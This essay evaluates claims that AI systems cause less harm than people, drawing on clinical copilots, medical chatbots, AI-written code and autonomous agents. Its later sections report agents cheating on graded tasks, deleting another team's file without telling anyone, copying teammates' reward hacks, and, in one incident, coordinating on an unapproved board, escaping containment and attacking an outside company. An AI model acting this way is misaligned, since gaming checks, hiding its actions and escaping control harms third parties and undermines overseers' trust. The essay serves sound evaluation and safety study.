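Academic doctors also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, selected because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the change as large. The share of plans in which the academic doctors found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The physicians on site found a reduction of only 4 points for the same patients. The academic doctors also judged the revised plan less harmful more often than they judged the original less harmful, by 25 percentage points. The physicians on site favored the original by 7 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

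People who read about the patients saw an improvement, but people who met them did not. This is consistent with the model improving the written plan more than the care. However, the readers may have been right on some points. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors valued that treatment more highly, and they had more training than the physicians on site.

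The laboratory results are harder to dispute:

- After the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anemia tests, and one was positive. Testing everyone with relevant symptoms found anemia in about 11%, so the model did worse than no selection at all.
- They ordered 15 more tests for urinary tract infection, of which one was positive.
- They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before treating. The health worker removed the test and kept the drug.
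- The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions barely changed.

Abaluck and colleagues also checked how well the health workers filtered the advice. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. Health workers were free to reject any suggestion, but they followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

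Agreement with the physicians on site is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because they missed about as many cases of anemia and urinary infection as the health workers did. The health workers knew they weren't treating anyone, so they may have taken less care, and the study can't show whether the patients would have been healthier. Still, the study is a strong reason to distrust ratings based only on notes, including those from Kenya.

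### What OpenAI claimed for AI Consult

OpenAI paid for the 2025 Kenyan study, helped to analyze it and chose the physicians who rated the notes. In OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company claimed that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The claim meets some of the steps of a sound evaluation better than others:

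| Step | How well the claim meets it |
|---|---|
| Find the new errors | Partly. The raters found no kind of error that was more common with the tool, but the evidence on harm came from 12 reports that staff chose to file. |
| Put errors on one scale | Not met. A visit with a dangerous error counts the same as a visit with a much less serious one. |
| Choose the human baseline | Met. The comparison was with officers in the same clinics without the tool. |
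| Measure exposure | Mostly met. The rate is per visit, but visits were longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0). |
| Separate the system's effect | Mostly met. Penda assigned officers at random and raters didn't know the groups, but they saw only notes that the tool had influenced. |
| Collect enough data | Met for errors in the notes, but not for patients' health. |

The time difference could matter in a crowded clinic. At those speeds, an officer using the tool would see about a fifth fewer patients an hour, and an error rate per visit doesn't count patients who give up waiting and leave without being seen. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the slowdown may have been temporary.

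OpenAI reported in the same post that patients' recovery did not differ significantly, and said that Penda was already running a randomized trial. This is more candid than Tesla's publicity for Full Self-Driving. The 29,000 figure is the number of visits in which a physician reading the notes would no longer find a treatment error, not the number of patients spared harm. It also holds only if every clinic keeps up the coaching, since the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% in the month before the coaching began.

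### When the public asks a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no clinician to check the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as whether to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or any source they liked.

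| Correct answers | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| What to do | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models could identify the conditions when given the whole scenario, so most of that ability was lost in conversation with users. Bean and colleagues also found that neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure, so evaluators have to test a chatbot with members of the public to learn how it affects them.

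The control group was a realistic baseline because people without a chatbot would look for advice somewhere else. But the scenarios were invented, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only another test with real users would show whether it does.

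An unrealistic test can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the chatbot to choose one of four lettered answers and prevented it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. If they are right, 51.6% is a poor estimate of what happens to users. Even a fair estimate would need to be compared with what people do without a chatbot, because they also sometimes stay home with emergencies.

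### More code, with unknown effects on users

Programming shows the gap between output and harm on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they go into the product. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by between 1.5 and 2.1 times, depending on how much of the company-wide increase is attributed to AI.

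The nearest thing to a measure of errors was the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. That share fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the company's total number of pull requests was multiplied by 3.1, so programmers were still undoing well over twice as many changes as before. Pull requests that fix bugs also grew faster than pull requests overall. Per programmer, bug fixes were multiplied by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

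A programmer can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If they miss faults that a person would have caught, the reversal rate can stay low while those faults build up in the product. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

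Much of the extra code may never reach anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. With the newest tools, saved code changes rose by 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but people's total use of new apps did not.

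The choice of exposure therefore has a large effect on any estimate of harm. Suppose each code change is as likely to contain a flaw as before, and all the changes end up in releases. With 2.8 times as many changes spread over 1.3 times as many releases, each release would contain about 2.2 times as many flaws. The error rate per change would be the same, although each release had become riskier. But if most of the additional code is in projects that nobody uses, the harm to users might hardly change. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

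Evidence on the quality of code written with AI is mixed. In an earlier study that He and colleagues cite, and that some of them worked on, the AI coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects at first but made their code more complex. In a controlled experiment they also cite, programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Complexity and ease of maintenance affect future mistakes, but neither measures harm to users.

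A count of harm would include security flaws and outages in code written with and without AI, weighted by how many people each affected. The company that He and colleagues studied already labels the pull requests it attributes to AI, so it could trace each serious failure to the change that caused it and check the label. The company would have had to start early, though, because AI-labeled pull requests went from almost none to about 90% of the total during the study, leaving little human-written code for comparison.

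## Judging claims that AI agents are safer than people

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task itself, for example by running code, changing files or sending payments, often with nobody checking each step. Claims that agents work more safely than people therefore resemble claims about driverless cars more than claims about assistants such as AI Consult. But office work has no equivalent of police reports or odometers, and the company that sells or runs the agent usually holds any records.

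### What the claim has to specify

Nobody can check a claim that an agent makes 60% fewer mistakes than people without further details. A checkable claim includes the task, the people in the comparison, the unit of exposure, the harm counted, the period and the version of the model. For example, a hypothetical company might report that from March to August 2026, version 3.1 of an agent paid 50,000 suppliers' invoices without supervision, and its mistakes cost $4 per invoice. The company's clerks paid another 50,000 invoices, chosen at random, and their mistakes cost $10 per invoice. Changing any of these details could change the result. The agent might do worse with foreign currencies, for instance, or do better than new clerks and worse than experienced ones.

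Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call such a specification an *evaluation contract*. They developed the idea from driverless cars, where people use the reports that companies file with regulators to compare the companies' safety, although regulators didn't design the reports for that. The contract sets out what has to be true before operating records can support a comparison. Its five requirements would apply to the invoice claim as follows:

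| Requirement | How the invoice claim could fail it |
|---|---|
| The outcome measured matches the claim | The company counts wrong payments but not late ones |
| Exposure means the same thing on both sides | The agent splits one invoice into several tasks, which lowers its errors per task |
| The claim covers only the conditions in the data | All the invoices were in a standard format, but the claim is about every kind |
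| Both sides record mistakes in the same way | Software logs all the agent's mistakes, while clerks report their own |
| Outsiders can see who chose the comparison, and can check it | The agent's seller picked the clerks |

Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start from the decision they face, work out what data it requires, and arrange to collect that data before the system goes into use. If the company never recorded its clerks' mistakes before replacing them, it can't recover the human baseline later. Under the contract, the operator can take part in the evaluation, because often only the operator has the logs, but it should publish its definitions and methods so that others can repeat the analysis. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is conceptual and that its use outside driving needs more study. The contract has no separate line for the model version, and evaluators of agents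 should add one because developers replace models so often.

### Giving people the same tasks

Researchers often omit the human side of a comparison or describe it too briefly to be useful. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on tests for AI models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, a report that includes a human baseline should give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These criteria would suit a test of office work equally well.

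*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) provides a careful human baseline for agents' skill. Professionals worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for being fast. The researchers recorded the professionals' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They dropped the rest, including some in which people had used forbidden AI tools. Excluding those makes sense when measuring how long tasks take, but a study of conduct would need them because they are the human counterpart of an agent's cheating.

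*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task with equal computing budgets and time limits, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. This sets a high bar for the AI's skill, but it would distort a comparison of harm. If two experts each did something harmful in 10% of tasks, independently of each other, the better of their attempts would be harmful in only 1% of tasks. An agent that did harm in 5% of tasks would then appear to do harm five times as often as people, even though it did so half as often as a typical expert.

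Evaluators can measure a human baseline for conduct too. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), 50 people each spent 10 to 12 hours on the same 24 tasks as the agents, for a total of 1,200 attempts. The tasks were games in which the players' interests partly conflict. If a particular harmful act occurred in none of the attempts, the rule of three would put the human rate below 1 in 400, which is precise enough to compare with a cheating rate of several percent. To measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator would need records of people's ordinary work.

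### What agents' cheating rates leave out

Several groups publish figures on how often agents cheat, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading or breaking the rules. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

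The tracker compares models with one another, and its main page lists no results for people. An employer can use it to choose between two agents, but not between an agent and a clerk.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine agents in ten categories, most of which planted a clue that led to a way to cheat, such as a log showing where a colleague had saved finished work. These are some of the cheating rates:

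| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 40% | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 100% | 78% |

A company choosing an agent needs the cheating rate for its own kind of work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average cheating rate, but in knowledge work, where agents wrote documents for clients and could copy a competitor's, Fable 5.1 cheated every time and Astra about half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a much worse average than either, yet it cheated less than both in knowledge work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar spread in machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, with rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across models and from 16.3% to 82.5% across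 types of task.

Anyone judging such a claim also needs to know how often the agent's work offers a chance to cheat. If one task in 50 does, an agent that takes 11% of its chances would cheat in about 0.2% of tasks. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. Instructions also matter. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of a chess task from asking agents to beat the best chess programs to asking them to show their ability against other players.

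Studies also differ in whether they report cheating as a share of successful attempts or of all attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of all logs. Since 41.5% of the attempts in the 2026 study succeeded, successful attempts with cheating made up about 15% of all its attempts. That is still about 50 times the NIST figure, so differences in the models, exercises or detection methods must explain most of the gap. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

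A fair comparison of cheating rates would require giving people and agents the same tasks and instructions, detecting cheating the same way, and observing people who behave as they do at work. The last condition is hard to meet because staff who know that researchers are recording their screens will probably cheat less than usual, which would make people look better than they are. Phan and colleagues found that agents that voiced suspicion of a test cheated no less.

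A count of cheating incidents does not measure harm, because it treats peeking at a colleague's draft, which may do no harm, the same as deleting another team's file, which may destroy a week's work.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

Databases of AI incidents record harm, but they can't show how often it happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents. A language model rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That percentage is a share of complaints, and the rate per task depends on how many tasks the agents did. If the complaints came from 36 million tasks, there was about one severe case per 300,000 tasks, and if they came from 3.6 million, about one per 30,000. Both figures leave out problems that users didn't post about.

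The number of reports is a product of three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{tasks} \times \text{harmful events per task} \times \text{share reported}$$

If use quadruples while the harm rate per task halves, total harm doubles even though each task is safer. If people also become twice as likely to report a problem, the number of reports rises fourfold.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares counts of AI incidents with case counts in an epidemic, which can rise because more people are ill or because more people get tested. Health agencies correct for late reports, divide by population and judge which phase the outbreak is in, such as rapid growth or a steady level. Abraham and colleagues tried the same with the AI Incident Database, which contributors compile from media coverage.

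Abraham and colleagues tested the method on driverless cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and mileage. Monthly counts of incidents in the database were only weakly correlated with official collision counts (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When they used each source to assign months to phases, the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Press coverage was therefore almost useless for telling what phase the collisions were in.

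From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data don't establish that the cars got safer.

For deepfakes, they had no count of uses, so they substituted the number of GitHub stars given to eight software projects. They acknowledge that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk. Evaluators of agents should be able to get better data, because companies that charge for agents' work have to track that work. A developer could publish monthly counts of each type of task alongside the known incidents, without revealing what any customer did.

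### When copies fail together

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, whereas a form that confuses one clerk may not confuse the next. A thousand runs of the model therefore carry less information than a thousand independent results would. The correction for clustering in hospital trials works here too, with runs in place of patients and scenarios in place of wards. The evaluator divides the number of runs by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that is between scenarios. If a test runs an agent five times in each of 25 scenarios and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the 125 runs are worth about 42 independent ones. Running each scenario 100 times would give 2,500 runs worth only about 50 independent ones, so the tester would learn far more by adding scenarios.

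Agents that share their work can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule in 7% of cases when working alone. Among agents that saw a shared record marking a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

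Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. A reviewer running on the same model approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated even after a warning.

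Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But the networks worked on only two programming problems. On one, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds, and on the other, none of 3,055 agents cheated. For predicting what would happen on a third problem, the effective sample size is closer to two than to thousands.

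The spread isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The experiments included no people, so they can't show whether human programmers would behave better. Vaid cites research in which people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so.

Agents also failed together outside such experiments, in July 2026. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a hacking test in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to fool the scoring software. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues note that the agents were running with reduced safeguards, so customers' agents may be less likely to do this. Counting 1,200 separate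 failures would exaggerate how often such failures happen, while averaging the damage over all of OpenAI's agents would hide that it came all at once.

Shared weaknesses matter most when one copy checks another's work. Suppose an agent makes 4 errors per 1,000 tasks and a checker normally misses 10% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, 0.4 errors per 1,000 tasks get through. If the checker is a copy that misses 60% of the agent's errors, 2.4 get through. Vaid's reviewer did far better than that, so copies don't always have the same weaknesses. A company should still measure how many of the agent's errors the copy misses before relying on it.

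### A rare failure that outweighs the common ones

The invoice claim meets most of the requirements so far but could still be wrong. Suppose each ordinary error costs $1,000, and clerks make 10 per 1,000 invoices while the agent makes 4. Suppose also that the agent falls for a fraud once in 100,000 invoices and loses $1 million each time.

| Cost per invoice | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $10 | $4 |
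| Million-dollar failures | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $10 | $14 |

The probability that a trial of 50,000 invoices includes at least one of these failures is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$$

The company therefore has a 61% chance of measuring a cost of $4 and announcing that the agent cuts losses by 60%, when it actually raises them by 40%. If one large failure occurs during the trial, the measured cost jumps to $24, so no possible result is close to the true cost of $14.

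The company can at least use the rule of three to estimate how common million-dollar failures might be. Seeing none in 50,000 invoices puts the rate below about 6 per 100,000, so these failures could still cost up to $60 per invoice. The agent saves $6 per invoice on ordinary errors, so it reduces losses overall only if million-dollar failures happen less than once in about 167,000 invoices. To show that by counting, the company would need about 500,000 invoices without such a failure.

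The clerks need the same scrutiny, because fraudsters fool people too. If clerks lose $1 million once in 250,000 invoices, their cost also comes to $14, and a trial of 50,000 invoices has only an 18% chance of including such a loss. It would be unfair to count a hypothetical disaster against the agent but only ordinary losses against the clerks.

A company can learn about rare failures faster by provoking them. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and the agent falls for 1% of the frauds, so it fails on one invoice in 100,000. Testing it on about 300 planted frauds would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while getting the same chance from ordinary invoices would take about 300,000. The planted frauds have to differ from one another, because similar ones provide less information (the design effect), and they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

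Limiting the damage an agent can do helps even with failures nobody has foreseen. If the agent can't lose more than $300,000 before a person has to approve further payments, the large failure costs $3 per invoice instead of $10, and the agent's total falls to $7, compared with $10 for the clerks. This works only if the person examines the payments, and people tend to check reliable machines poorly.

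### What carries over from cars and hospitals

Earlier automation gives grounds for optimism. Both Waymo and the insurers' institute found about 80% fewer injury crashes with driverless cars than with human drivers, so a machine working unsupervised can be much safer than the average person despite its new errors. In Sydney, serious prescribing errors fell by over 40% even though the software introduced new ones. A list of alarming new failures therefore does not prove that agents do more harm overall.

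Agents are also easier to evaluate than cars in some ways. A company can randomly assign each task to an agent or a person, which avoids the confounding that weakened many studies of driver assistance, and a large company might handle 500,000 tasks in a few weeks. Staff can often undo a mistake by restoring a file or recalling a payment. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff. Evaluating common errors could therefore take months instead of the decade or more it took for antilock brakes and mammography software.

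Waymo's results concern one company's driving in a few cities, and they aren't evidence that an agent pays invoices well. An agent with access to a company's payments or databases can also do damage far beyond the scale of its task, whereas a car can hit only what is near it. Fraudsters will look for inputs that make an agent fail and then use them against every copy, while few people try to make a driverless car crash. In Gray Swan's public contests, people trying to defeat models' safeguards succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so the average understates what a skilled attacker can do. A harm rate measured over months without a serious attack could be far too low for a month with one.

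The findings about how people behave around automation probably carry over best to AI agents. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, and staff will likewise give agents the easier tasks unless someone assigns the work at random. Supervisors who rarely see an agent fail will get worse at noticing when it does. Results also depend heavily on how an organization introduces a system. After two children's hospitals installed the same ordering software, deaths rose sharply in Pittsburgh and showed no clear change in Seattle. A company that hears of good results elsewhere should therefore still run its own comparison while it has clerks to compare the agent with.
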